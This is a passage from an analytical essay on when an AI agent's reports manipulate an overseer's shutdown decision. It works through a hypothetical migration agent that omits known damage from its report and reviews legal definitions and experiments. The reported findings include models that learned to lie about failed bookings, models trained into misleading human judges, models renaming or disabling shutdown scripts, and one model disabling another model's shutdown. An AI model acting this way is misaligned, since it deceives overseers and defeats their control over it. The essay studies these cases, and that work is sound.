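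Suppose the overseer would stop the agent after spending an afternoon with the complete logs. If the incomplete report tends to make the overseer let the agent run instead, the report is manipulative under Tarsney's definition, whatever the agent wanted. But this holds only if "available" information includes the company's own records. Tarsney uses the term to mean information available to humanity as a whole, such as pages on the public internet. That makes sense for political messages and product reviews, but a company's database logs are private. Read literally, the definition would depend on what the overseer would endorse without ever learning about the deleted addresses.

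Whether the true argument is manipulative depends on what a fully informed overseer would do. If they would let the migration continue, the argument leads to the right choice. But if the script is still deleting addresses and they would accept late invoices to stop it, the answer about two thousand customers is manipulative, even though it is correct and relevant and the overseer asked for it. Tarsney says that true statements can mislead by presenting an unrepresentative sample of the facts, but it still seems harsh to call a straight answer to a direct question manipulative. The harshness matters less because Tarsney's remedy is to have a separate AI system add the missing context, not to suppress the statement.

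### Classifying the method

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, distinguish two kinds of influence by their method rather than their outcome. In both, a system produces output in a manner likely to shape, reinforce or change what someone believes, prefers or does. Rationally persuasive output relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's autonomy or the quality of their decision-making.

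El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish harm from the process of persuasion from harm in its outcome. Giving a babysitter good reasons to cook a nutritious meal involves no harm in the process, even if the child turns out to be allergic to an ingredient. They concentrate on process partly because outcomes vary so much between people. Advice to count calories, for instance, can help one person and harm another who is already underweight.

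By this test, the incomplete report is probably manipulative. They list cherry-picking, along with default options and decoys, among the features that contribute to persuasion, and a report that mentions the passed tests but not the known damage misrepresents the state of the work. Unlike the definition from Kenton and colleagues, this one doesn't depend on whether the overseer's response benefits the agent, so the AI's indifference to shutdown doesn't change the result.

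The true argument is rational persuasion, though not purely so, because an answer about missing invoices describes a loss. El-Sayed and colleagues note that people tend to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. They concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach, for example, may cite good evidence for exercise and shame the client in the same conversation.

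Methods are easier to score than semi-ideal choices, which helps explain why benchmarks use them. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge rate 13,000 conversations between language models on fifteen strategies, from fabrication to emotional blackmail, scoring each from 0 to 10. But the test still involves motive, since its definition of manipulation refers to the manipulator's "predefined goals", and the judge reads the model's written reasoning as well as its replies to help identify hidden strategic intentions.

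### A standard made for shutdown

Carey and Everitt wrote a behavioural standard specifically for the shutdown problem. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it has three properties:

- **Obedience.** If the instruction is to shut down, the agent shuts down with certainty.
- **Vigilance.** The agent's behaviour ensures that the overseer is vigilant, in the sense defined earlier.
- **Caution.** Shutting the agent down has an expected value to the human of at least zero, the neutral level.

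Together these conditions ensure that the agent is beneficial on average. If a vigilant overseer lets the agent continue, continuing is at least as good as stopping, given what the overseer knows. If the overseer asks for a shutdown, the agent stops. So the average result is at least as good as that of always stopping, which caution requires to be zero or better.

Carey and Everitt find definitions based on intent somewhat intuitive, but they prefer definitions based on behaviour because testers can check behaviour without access to the agent's internals. Testers also don't have to assume, for example, that the agent maximizes a utility function. The standard applies to an agent and an overseer together, so the same agent could meet it with an overseer who reads the logs but fail it with one who reads only the Friday report.

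Carey and Everitt also connect the standard to a test of control proposed by Alex Turner. An agent passes the test if people whose values changed, and who gave different instructions, would still be at least as well off as if the agent had shut down. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent passes for every change that leaves the overseer vigilant if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. A chat bot that manipulates its user, works out what the user really wants and does that instead of what the user says can be beneficial, but it fails the test because it would still disobey if the user came to want simply to be obeyed.

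Carey and Everitt acknowledge that the standard permits some manipulation. An agent could influence the overseer's mood, preferences or instructions about matters other than shutdown, provided it did enough good to justify letting it continue. Their example is an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. An agent could also manipulate the overseer into being vigilant. If the database agent exaggerated every fault until its frightened overseer stopped it each week, it could still meet all three conditions.

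Carey and Everitt add that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown through threats, deception or withholding information. The earlier example of an agent that sends the same smooth report every week suggests that this claim is too strong. Damage occurred in only one week out of ten, so the overseer who let the agent run was vigilant, but in that week the agent avoided shutdown by withholding information. The standard ensures only that the overseer does well enough on average, so the overseer can still make individual decisions without facts the agent has.

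The true argument raises a different problem, which caution is meant to rule out. An agent can avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose that continuing the migration is worth −0.5 to the overseer, but stopping halfway is worth −1 because the invoices depend on it. A vigilant overseer can let the agent continue, since the agent's argument for continuing is sound. But the way the agent arranged the work fails the standard. If it could have moved the records in batches and kept the old database able to send invoices, it made its own argument true by not doing so.

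### "Objective or effect" in European law

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act refers to both purpose and effect. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques with the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025.

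In the EU AI Act, the word "effect" suggests that manipulation doesn't require intent, while "purposefully" suggests that it does. The drafting history supports the first reading. The original proposal covered systems intended to modify behaviour, and the final text added those that merely have that effect, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. But Franklin and colleagues, working from the 2023 draft, tied "purposefully" to the system's own intent, to separate systematic manipulation from incidental manipulation.

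The Commission's February 2025 guidelines don't require intent by the company. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the guidelines describe purposefully manipulative techniques as ones that exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or situational factors. The law firm Freshfields summarizes them as techniques that are "designed or objectively aim" to influence behaviour. Another firm, DLA Piper (2025), says that no human has to intend to deceive, as long as the AI system deploys the techniques. On this reading, the purpose belongs to the technique, much as a function belongs to a "watch next video" button.

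The guidelines exempt incidental manipulation if the company took appropriate measures to prevent and mitigate it, which makes the rule resemble a standard of care. For Franklin and colleagues, a lack of system intent would be enough to exclude incidental manipulation from the definition, whereas the exemption in the guidelines also depends on the company's precautions. Similarly, under the guidelines, a chatbot that misleads people by making things up is not a prohibited practice if its provider has warned them that this can happen.

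The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are not binding. The Commission said in the cover note that they would apply only after formal adoption, once all the language versions were ready. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, says on its page *Prohibited practices* that they have been available in every official EU language since 29 July 2025.

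The incomplete report could meet several of the Article's conditions. Freshfields describes deceptive techniques as including misleading information that has the effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour, and the overseer makes a decision that they would not have made with the full facts. The ban probably would not apply, however, because the harm must be significant. Under the guidelines, significance depends on factors such as severity, scale and reversibility, and some late invoices are unlikely to qualify. The same omission could easily qualify if the agent were moving hospital prescriptions and deleted the doses. The agent's indifference to shutdown would not settle either case, although the company might argue that the effect was incidental and point to its precautions. The true argument is lawful persuasion because it is open and accurate.

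Much of what a developer's staff and an experimental agent say to each other about shutdown falls outside the Act. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that the Act doesn't cover research, development or testing before a system reaches the market, except for real-world tests.

### A developer's rule for disagreement

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, sets out how the company wants Claude to behave and why. It allows Claude to disagree with its overseers, including about shutdown and retraining, by raising concerns, proposing alternatives, asking for further authorization or declining to take part. Claude may not use deception or sabotage, secretly hold back effort, copy itself elsewhere or resist being shut down. It should change people's minds through legitimate means such as evidence and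 sound argument, not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. The constitution treats it as a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable telling people how it is influencing them.

This rule classifies influence mostly by its means. An agent that wants to keep running may say so and give its reasons, so the true argument is acceptable whatever its motive. The incomplete report is harder to classify. The constitution's ban on deception covers selective emphasis, but only when Claude is trying to create a false impression, so it may not cover an omission meant only to save time, which the condition from Soares and colleagues also does not cover. Under the constitution, Claude should also be proactively transparent with its overseers about anything safety-relevant. The report breaches that duty if the deleted addresses count as safety-relevant, whatever the agent's reason for keeping quiet.

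### Harmless speech

One objection to judging speech by its function or effect is that this condemns too much. Kenton and colleagues admit that their definition could include graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, jokes that briefly plant a false belief, and stories with plot twists. El-Sayed and colleagues list "reference-point framing" as a feature that can contribute to persuasion, and it is hard to describe partial damage without framing it. "Most of the records are intact" and "some of the records are damaged" start from different reference points. An honest report containing either sentence avoids being classed as manipulative only because of the requirement that the output be likely to degrade someone's decision-making.

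Kenton and colleagues reply that they would rather know about all such behaviour for the sake of safety, even when it does some good. Tarsney argues that AI systems should meet stricter standards than people do. We let a car maker advertise a safety award without mentioning that a competitor won a more credible one, because we have learned to expect this and people are roughly equally persuasive. AI systems can produce such messages in enormous quantities and tailor them to each reader, and they may become much better at persuasion than we are.

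The seriousness of the objection depends on what happens to speech that meets the definition. If another system adds a note of context to it, a few unnecessary notes do little harm. A legal ban has to be narrower, and the AI Act limits its ban with a threshold of significant harm. A training penalty could do more harm than either. If designers penalized an agent for anything that made shutdown less likely, it would learn to leave the two thousand invoices out of its answer, which would mislead the overseer in favor of shutdown.

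Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that behavioural definitions group simple, less dangerous cases with the strategic deception that people worry about most. Berger instead defines strategic deception using beliefs and desires, understood broadly as any states that guide behaviour in the right way, so that even a thermostat has them in an extremely limited form. To deceive strategically, a system must believe that something is false, want someone else to believe it, and act as it does for that reason. The indifferent agent believes that the records are damaged but has no desire for the overseer to think otherwise, so its report is not strategic deception. This classification helps someone looking for agents that scheme, but it doesn't help an overseer decide whether to rely on the report.

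### What the overseer would otherwise have decided

Whether a statement changed someone's decision depends on what they would have decided without it. Tarsney compares the person's choice with the one they would have made if the speaker had not intervened at all. For a weekly report, the comparison is with the choice they would have made if they had received no report.

Suppose again that the overseer would stop the agent after seeing all the logs, and that the chance of a shutdown is 0.6 after the full report and 0.1 after the incomplete one. One overseer would be alarmed to get no report and would then stop the agent with probability 0.4. The incomplete report lowers this overseer's chance of making the right decision, so it is manipulative. Another overseer lets agents run unless there is news of trouble, and with no report would stop this one with probability only 0.05. The incomplete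 report slightly raises that overseer's chance of making the right decision, so it is not manipulative by Tarsney's test. The test therefore gives the more trusting overseer less protection, even though the text and the omission are the same in both cases.

The AI Act also refers to a decision that a person "would not have otherwise taken". According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Act follows EU consumer law on distortion. Consumer law requires proof only that a practice is likely to influence an average consumer, not that it changed anybody's decision. But the average consumer is a less useful standard when a system tailors its messages to one person, and an agent may have only one overseer.

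A better baseline for reports is the report that the overseer should have received, because silence isn't neutral for an agent whose job includes reporting. Compared with the full report, the incomplete one lowers the chance of shutdown from 0.6 to 0.1 for both overseers. Using this baseline requires somebody to specify what a full report contains.

People can partly measure the effect. Tarsney describes comparing what people choose before seeing a system's output, after seeing it, and under conditions as close to semi-ideal as possible, but estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model. A company with one agent could run a smaller test in a few randomly chosen weeks. After the overseer's initial decision, it would give them the full logs and a day to read them, then ask for the decision again. Frequent reversals in the same direction would show that the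 agent's reports are misleading the overseer, but not whether the agent intends this.

### What the overseer ought to decide

The definition of shutdown instructability compares the value of continuing with the value of stopping, so applying it doesn't require knowing what the overseer would otherwise have decided. But Carey and Everitt acknowledge that this makes vigilance and caution "value-laden", since both depend on the human's true utility function. If designers supply their own idea of the right decision, an agent could meet the standard by steering overseers towards whatever the designers prefer.

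Tarsney defines manipulation as leading people away from what they would endorse themselves with the information in front of them, which leaves the decision to them. If manipulation instead meant leading people away from the objectively best decision, an AI system could hide evidence about the side effects of vaccines so that people would correctly conclude that vaccines are generally safe, without this counting as manipulation. Tarsney thinks we shouldn't accept that kind of paternalism from AI systems.

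Someone still has to judge which information is relevant and how much time is enough. Definitions that focus on method also require judgement. El-Sayed and colleagues refer to the "quality" of decision-making, which needs its own standard, and the AI Act refers to an "informed decision". Franklin and colleagues propose to define an informed decision partly by the absence of manipulation, which is circular if the purpose is to find out what manipulation is.

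These remaining judgements seem easier to make than the one they replace. People can agree that an overseer should hear about deleted billing addresses while disagreeing about whether the damage justifies a shutdown. But a standard based on the overseer's informed choice protects only the overseer. An overseer whose bonus depends on finishing the migration might read the complete logs and still let the agent run. Under Tarsney's definition, the incomplete report would then not be manipulative with respect to that choice, even if every customer with a missing address would have wanted the agent stopped.

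## Experiments on trained systems

In a simulation, researchers write the reward, so they decide whether a system has a reason to influence someone. They can then remove that reason, keep everything else the same, and measure how much influence remains. Outside a laboratory, people can argue indefinitely about whether a system had such a reason.

### Simulations with a known incentive

Farquhar and colleagues ran two simulations to test path-specific objectives, which score an action only by effects that don't pass through a protected part of the world. In the smaller one, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. The agent can clear it by pushing the person into a river. A standard agent does this and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long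 path, because it calculates as if the person will stay in the way whatever it does, and so finds no gain in pushing.

Farquhar and colleagues then gave the path-specific agent a one-in-ten chance of acting at random at each step. It sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident and then deliberately took the short path, which raised its average score to 1.43. The task gave it no way to pull the person out. The agent won't deliberately create such an opportunity, but it will use one that it has created by accident.

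Barging earns nothing in itself, so the task has no incentive like the ten minutes saved by the incomplete report. Suppose the first shove also earned 0.5 because there was a coin under the person's feet. Even with the person's position held fixed in the calculation, shoving and then taking the long path would score 1.5, against 1 for the long path alone. The path-specific agent would shove the person to get the coin, and would then find the short path open.

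The larger simulation does include influence of this kind. Neural networks recommend articles of ten types to ten types of user and receive a reward of 1 for each click. Users who get good recommendations visit more often. By assumption, they also become more interested in whatever they are shown. Each network learns from the clicks, and every ten steps the best-scoring networks replace the worst. This replacement creates an incentive to change users, because a network whose users have developed predictable tastes scores better and so is less likely to be replaced.

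To remove the incentive, Farquhar and colleagues changed the score that determines which networks survive. They calculated it as if users' tastes had stayed the same, had developed as they would under random recommendations, or had followed a simple rule. Over 100 runs, all three versions slowed the drift in users' tastes by similar amounts without meaningful loss of accuracy. None of them stopped the drift entirely, and even random recommendations caused some.

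These results separate three sources of influence. Random recommendations show how far tastes move just because people see articles. The path-specific networks add a side effect of accurate recommendations, which keep showing people the same topics. The ordinary networks add the effect of the incentive.

The path-specific score gives a network no credit for changing users' tastes, but accurate recommendations change them anyway. This side effect is the closest laboratory parallel to incidental influence by a shutdown-indifferent agent. Farquhar and colleagues also tried an older method that weakens the incentive to change tastes by moving networks between groups of users at every step. It reduced the drift in tastes at first but led to more drift later, because it also made the recommendations more accurate.

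Farquhar and colleagues call influence intentional when an agent both has an incentive to influence something and does influence it. By this definition, the drift in users' tastes that remains after they remove the incentive is unintentional. They still treat it as a safety problem, because removing an incentive does not make a system safe when users' tastes also shift without one. They add that, as designers, they don't really know how a system should behave towards users' preferences.

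The simulation can't show how large such side effects are in real life, because its designers chose the rule that makes interest grow with exposure. The simulated users also have no beliefs, so nobody can mislead them, and the networks choose topics from a list instead of writing a report. Most importantly, nobody in the simulation decides whether to shut a network down.

### Language models trained on approval

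A language model can choose what to tell people, and its training often depends on how they respond. Two studies from 2024 examined what models learn from such training, using models that are old and small by today's standards.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a safety-tuned model with eight billion parameters on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, a user asks for a booking, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. The simulated users tended to rate honest reports of the error badly. After training, the model often told them that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations, it tried to talk them out of the trip or carried on as if it had never attempted the booking. This setting resembles the Friday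 report, since an agent is describing its own failed work to someone who has no other source of information.

The model did almost none of this before training, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In another setting, the model gave therapist-style advice, and only some users rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their habits, while still treating other users appropriately. The trained model then scored no differently from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

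When Williams and colleagues gave the model two descriptions of the same user that differed only in character traits, it encouraged the dependent version and not the independent one. The model may have aimed to get good ratings, but a habit of encouraging people who sound dependent would produce the same result, because those traits had predicted the ratings throughout training. To help tell these explanations apart, researchers could make dependent users dislike encouragement and tell the model about the change without retraining it.

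Williams and colleagues also had the model write out its reasoning before answering. In this reasoning, the model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, though it often showed a willingness to manipulate them for their supposed benefit. In an example that Micah Carroll described in a talk, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (2024), the model planned to leave out the negative consequences of taking methamphetamine and focus on the benefits. Such passages look like evidence of intent if they show how the model reached its answers. Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion, because earlier work had found that a model's written reasoning can differ from the process that produces its answer.

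Attempts to remove the behaviour had mixed results. When another model screened out harmful conversations before training, the booking assistant stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to discourage people from booking. It told one user who wanted tickets for an international film festival that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring. Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, because the incentive remains and the manipulation returns in a subtler form. Making an agent indifferent to shutdown would likewise not remove any preference for good news among the people who grade its reports.

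The other study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), used real people to judge models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce answers that people are likely to approve. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote short programs. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts. The question-answering model's reward came from a scorer trained either on judgements of similar answers or on people's general preferences between chatbots. The programming model was rewarded when its programs passed two simple tests.

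| Training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and supported them with more convincing invented evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests that judges devised. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. The problem therefore seemed to come from the reward rather than from training itself.

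Wen and colleagues call this effect "unintended", meaning that developers did not set out to produce it. They don't claim that the models intended anything, or that the models had no aim.

A later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, weakens the study considerably. It found that the training code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The scorer never saw the passage. The model usually couldn't learn to be right, and the scorer couldn't have rewarded it for being right, so it could only learn to sound right.

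Chandna and colleagues repeated the general-preference version with full passages, a newer model and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original. They did not repeat the study with human judges. With the newer model and cut passages, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the original pattern depended on more than the missing text. They also found that the code for the programming experiment cut off about a third of the problems, but they did not retrain the model used in that experiment. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a longer version of the critique, they say they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the programming result.

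That version includes a reply from Wen's team, who say that training software commonly cuts long inputs and that a scorer without the passage imitates people who have no time to check one. They add that "intentionality is a spectrum", still referring to what developers intend. This is a weak defence of the claim about standard practice, because the paper did not tell readers about either feature. But a scorer who sees only the answer is in much the same position as the overseer who sees only the Friday report. The corrected experiment suggests that a model can learn to be right when it has the facts and the scorer can check them. A company that lets people grade weekly reports without opening the database would recreate the faulty experiment.

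Chandna and colleagues question how often ordinary training with paid graders produces models that mislead people, but they don't dispute that training on human approval rewards models for doing so. Their objections don't undermine the results of Williams and colleagues, although those results come from simulated users whom the researchers designed to reward bad behaviour.

### Are present models indifferent to shutdown?

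A shutdown-indifferent model would make no effort to avoid being shut down. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen leading models for this. Each model worked through a series of maths problems, running a command to get the next one. Partway through, it received a warning that running the command again would trigger a script to shut it down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

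Telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time when told that the instruction took priority over any other. Thorstad points out that most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4, and that none of the tasks involved serious harm.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers used a stricter count, treating any action other than immediately asking for the next problem as a failure, even an attempt to save work first.

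- With no instruction about shutdown, the model complied in 7% of 1,000 runs.
- With advance warning that it might receive a shutdown message and must comply, it complied in 84%. In the other runs, its actions included trying to rename the shutdown script or remove the permission to run it.
- With a clear statement that shutdown took priority and that it should keep asking for problems, it complied in every run. It still did so when told that a newer model would replace it and that it would be wiped.
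- With the original instructions but a shutdown request that came only after it had submitted its answers, it again complied in every run.

The clarified instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. The researchers concluded that the models were trying to finish the maths because their instructions conflicted, and that the experiment gives little evidence of a drive to survive. They didn't claim that their wording would work everywhere. Palisade Research, which published the original task, had tried clearer prompts that reduced the resistance but didn't eliminate it.

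A commenter on the post objected that obeying a clear instruction doesn't show that a model lacks the reasoning behind resistance. The model might recognise that avoiding shutdown would help it finish its task but give more weight to the instruction. One of the researchers replied that resisting shutdown to finish an assigned task differs from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that the experiment no longer counts as evidence of that tendency.

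For shutdown indifference, it doesn't matter much whether a model resists shutdown to survive or to finish its task. The ordinary agent in the mathematical models has no drive to survive either. It avoids shutdown only because it can't score points at its task afterwards, and utility indifference removes that reason. A model that renames a shutdown script in order to finish some maths problems is behaving like the ordinary agent, not the indifferent one. Clear instructions stop it by giving it a reason to let the shutdown happen, which isn't indifference either.

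Newer models comply more often, at least when they can tell who is asking. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of software work and gave seven models a way to check that each request came from a trusted operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of the time on three collections of tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed no more than 0.3% of the time on any collection. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for the open model Qwen 3.8 27B.

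Models complied less often when Biyani and colleagues took away their means of checking requests. On one collection, Fable 5's failure rate rose from 0% to 23.0%, and Qwen's reached 47.5%. In most of the additional failures, the model silently carried on. These figures partly reflect sensible suspicion. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored real requests, also stopped for 26 of 32 fake ones hidden in files it was reading, while Fable 5 stopped for one.

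Compliance also depended on the reason given for stopping. In the tests with verification, models complied most reliably when told that the requesting team had cancelled the task and would not use the work. This fits the idea that they resist stopping in order to finish the task. When models did not comply, their stated reasons often put the task first or mentioned that it was nearly done, but Biyani and colleagues warn that such statements don't establish a model's motive.

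A model can also interfere with the shutdown of other systems. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another AI model with which it had a history of good interactions. The researchers said their prompts did not stress the importance of completing any task. Utility indifference concerns only the agent's own shutdown, so it would not obviously prevent this. Database agents on a team could each be indifferent to their own shutdown and still write reports that protected one another.

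All these experiments measure how a model responds to a shutdown that someone has already ordered or announced. Biyani and colleagues note that a model would score as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown. The agent that sends the incomplete report would also score as fully compliant.

### A direct test

The shutdown experiments tested models as their developers supplied them. None of these models had been trained by an indifference method, so the experiments can't show whether an indifferent objective has the effects that the theorems predict. Other researchers have trained agents with objectives designed to keep them from resisting shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes small grid worlds in which an agent could press a button to disable a tile that might shut it down. Agents trained with the transformed goal usually behaved as intended,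 while those trained in other ways almost never did. The paper also tested language models, but gave them the goal in a prompt instead of training them on it. The prompt reduced their attempts to avoid shutdown. Cullen and colleagues' *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026) covers language models as well as the grid worlds that Thorstad discusses.

A limited search found no study in which a language model trained to be shutdown-indifferent reports on its work to people who can actually stop it. Researchers could build such a study from existing parts by training two copies of a language model on the same job, such as moving records. One copy would receive no further reward once an overseer stopped it, while the other would receive the compensating reward from utility indifference. Both would report to overseers who saw only the reports and could end the run. Researchers could pay these overseers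 more for decisions that they still agreed with after reading the full logs, much as Wen and colleagues paid their judges more for correct verdicts.

The important step is to swap how the overseers react, as in the earlier example with two reports, without retraining either copy. One group of overseers might first read about past projects in which a reported fault turned out to be serious, and become quick to stop an agent that admits one. Another group might read about projects in which thin reports had concealed damage. Each copy would see some of its overseer's previous decisions, so that it could work out which kind of reader it had. If full reports take slightly longer to write, different kinds of agent should behave differently:

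| Kind of agent | Overseer alarmed by reported faults | Overseer alarmed by thin reports |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, loses reward when stopped | Incomplete report | Full report |
| Shutdown-indifferent, saves time | Incomplete report | Incomplete report |
| Has a trained habit of reassuring people | Incomplete report | Incomplete report |
| Trained to even out the odds of shutdown | Full report | Incomplete report |

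If the chances of shutdown are as before, 0.6 after the alarming report and 0.1 after the other, the agent in the last row would choose whichever report alarmed its reader. It would have no preference for staying on, but it would choose its words for their effect on the shutdown decision. If training like Cullen and colleagues' taught a language model to do this, the swap would reveal it.

The swap can't distinguish the agent that saves time from the one with a habit of reassurance, because neither responds to the change in overseers. Researchers could tell them apart by making the full report as quick to write as the partial one, for example by supplying a list of faults that the agent only has to attach. An agent that had left out the faults to save time would no longer have a reason to do so, whereas a habit would probably persist. A small reward for disclosure would provide a further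 check, because it should be enough to change the indifferent agent's report but not the ordinary one's.

A model might also send the same report to everyone because it hasn't detected that its overseers differ. If the ordinary copy doesn't change its reports after the swap either, the test isn't sensitive enough to show that the other copy is indifferent. To test whether the copies detect differences between overseers, researchers could also ask both, in separate runs, to predict what each overseer would do.

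Showing that a model does not respond to a change takes a lot of data. Researchers would need nearly 400 reports for each kind of overseer to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in omissions from 60% of reports to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level. Reading them would take a long time, though Wen and colleagues' study took 150 hours of human work.

The model would also have to treat the decision as real. In Google DeepMind's experiment with advance warning, 89% of Gemini's non-compliant runs raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. Biyani and colleagues had AI judges estimate how likely their transcripts were to come from a test. Transcripts based on recordings of real developers at work scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 for genuine use, while those based on standard benchmarks scored at least 0.95. A test of reports could also start from recordings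 of real database migrations, with the fault already in the logs and the weekly report not yet written.

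## Studies of people and of systems in use

In several experiments, a robot asked a person not to switch it off. An experimenter secretly controlled each robot and had it speak lines written in advance. These robots had no objectives and made no plans, so if their words changed what people did, the robots' own aims can't explain it.

### Robots that ask to stay on

*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching …* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) reports the clearest of these experiments. The 85 participants, almost all of them students, spent about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot called Nao, planning a week's activities and playing a question game. A voice on a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot said nothing to 42 of them. It said "Please do not switch me off!" to the other 43 and added that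 it was scared it would never get light again.

Thirteen of the 43 people who heard its plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't. The groups were small, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 42 percentage points. Those who switched the robot off despite its plea hesitated for 10.00 seconds on average, compared with 4.69 seconds among those who heard no plea.

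The robot had joked and talked about its birthday with about half the participants, and had only recorded answers from the rest. This made no significant difference to how many people left it on when it pleaded. Among those who heard the plea and switched the robot off anyway, people who had met the businesslike version hesitated for 14.36 seconds, compared with 6.19 seconds for the others. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that people struggled to make sense of a sudden show of emotion from a machine that had shown none before.

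When asked why they had left the robot on, eight people said they felt sorry for it and six said they didn't want to act against its will. The robot, Nao, had no fear or will, so these people were responding to a false impression. Others gave reasons that didn't depend on that impression. Three said they had simply been given a choice, and two were curious whether the robot would keep interacting with them.

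The experimenters wrote the plea to find out whether it would make people reluctant to switch the robot off, and the robot itself had no intention. The experiment therefore shows that a machine's speech can change a shutdown decision even when the machine has no aim, but not how often machines would produce such speech unprompted. If a language model repeated the same plea because it had learned it from science fiction, the listener would probably react in much the same way.

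The comparison with a silent robot also doesn't show why the plea worked. Anything the robot said at that moment would have been surprising, and one participant gave surprise as a reason for leaving it on. A third group, in which the robot announced its battery level instead, would have helped separate the effect of surprise from that of the appeal to pity.

Leaving Nao on also had no downside for the participants and broke no instruction, whereas an overseer may have good reason to stop an agent. Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, came closer to that situation. They told 106 students at the start to switch Nao off after finishing a task with it. As each student went to do so, the robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." Thirty-five students (33%) left it on.

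That figure includes people who only said they didn't know what to do. The robot pleaded with everyone, so nobody knows how many would have held back without the plea. Putting students in charge of the robot, rather than on an equal footing with it, made no significant difference to how many held back, but those in charge rejected the plea faster and gave in to it more slowly. Őrsi (2024), in *Certain psychological aspects of human-robot interactions*, reports average pauses ranging from 8.76 seconds in the fastest group to 45.2 seconds in the slowest.

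The experimenter, who was sitting behind a partition in the same room, told the participants who held back that they could switch the robot off without harming it, and they then did so. This may matter more to overseers than the initial hesitation. Őrsi and colleagues weren't testing the reassurance, but the result suggests that the plea's effect was easy to undo when people could ask somebody else.

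In an earlier experiment, reported in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) had people play a logic game alongside iCat, a robot with a cat's face, and then told them to switch it off. They had warned participants that this would permanently erase the robot's memory and personality. All 38 people whose results they analysed switched the robot off, although it pleaded with them. Participants took 34.5 seconds on average if the robot had been clever and agreeable during the game, and 11.8 seconds if it had been neither.

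Since every participant heard pleas, the gap between those times reflects how the robot had behaved earlier. Each group had only 8 to 11 people, and Bartneck and colleagues advise interpreting the results with great care. If the effect is real, a machine can make people slower to switch it off just by being good at its job and pleasant to work with. It would be odd to call that manipulation. The database agent might gain similar goodwill from a year of competent migrations, and its overseer might then read a report with little detail more charitably.

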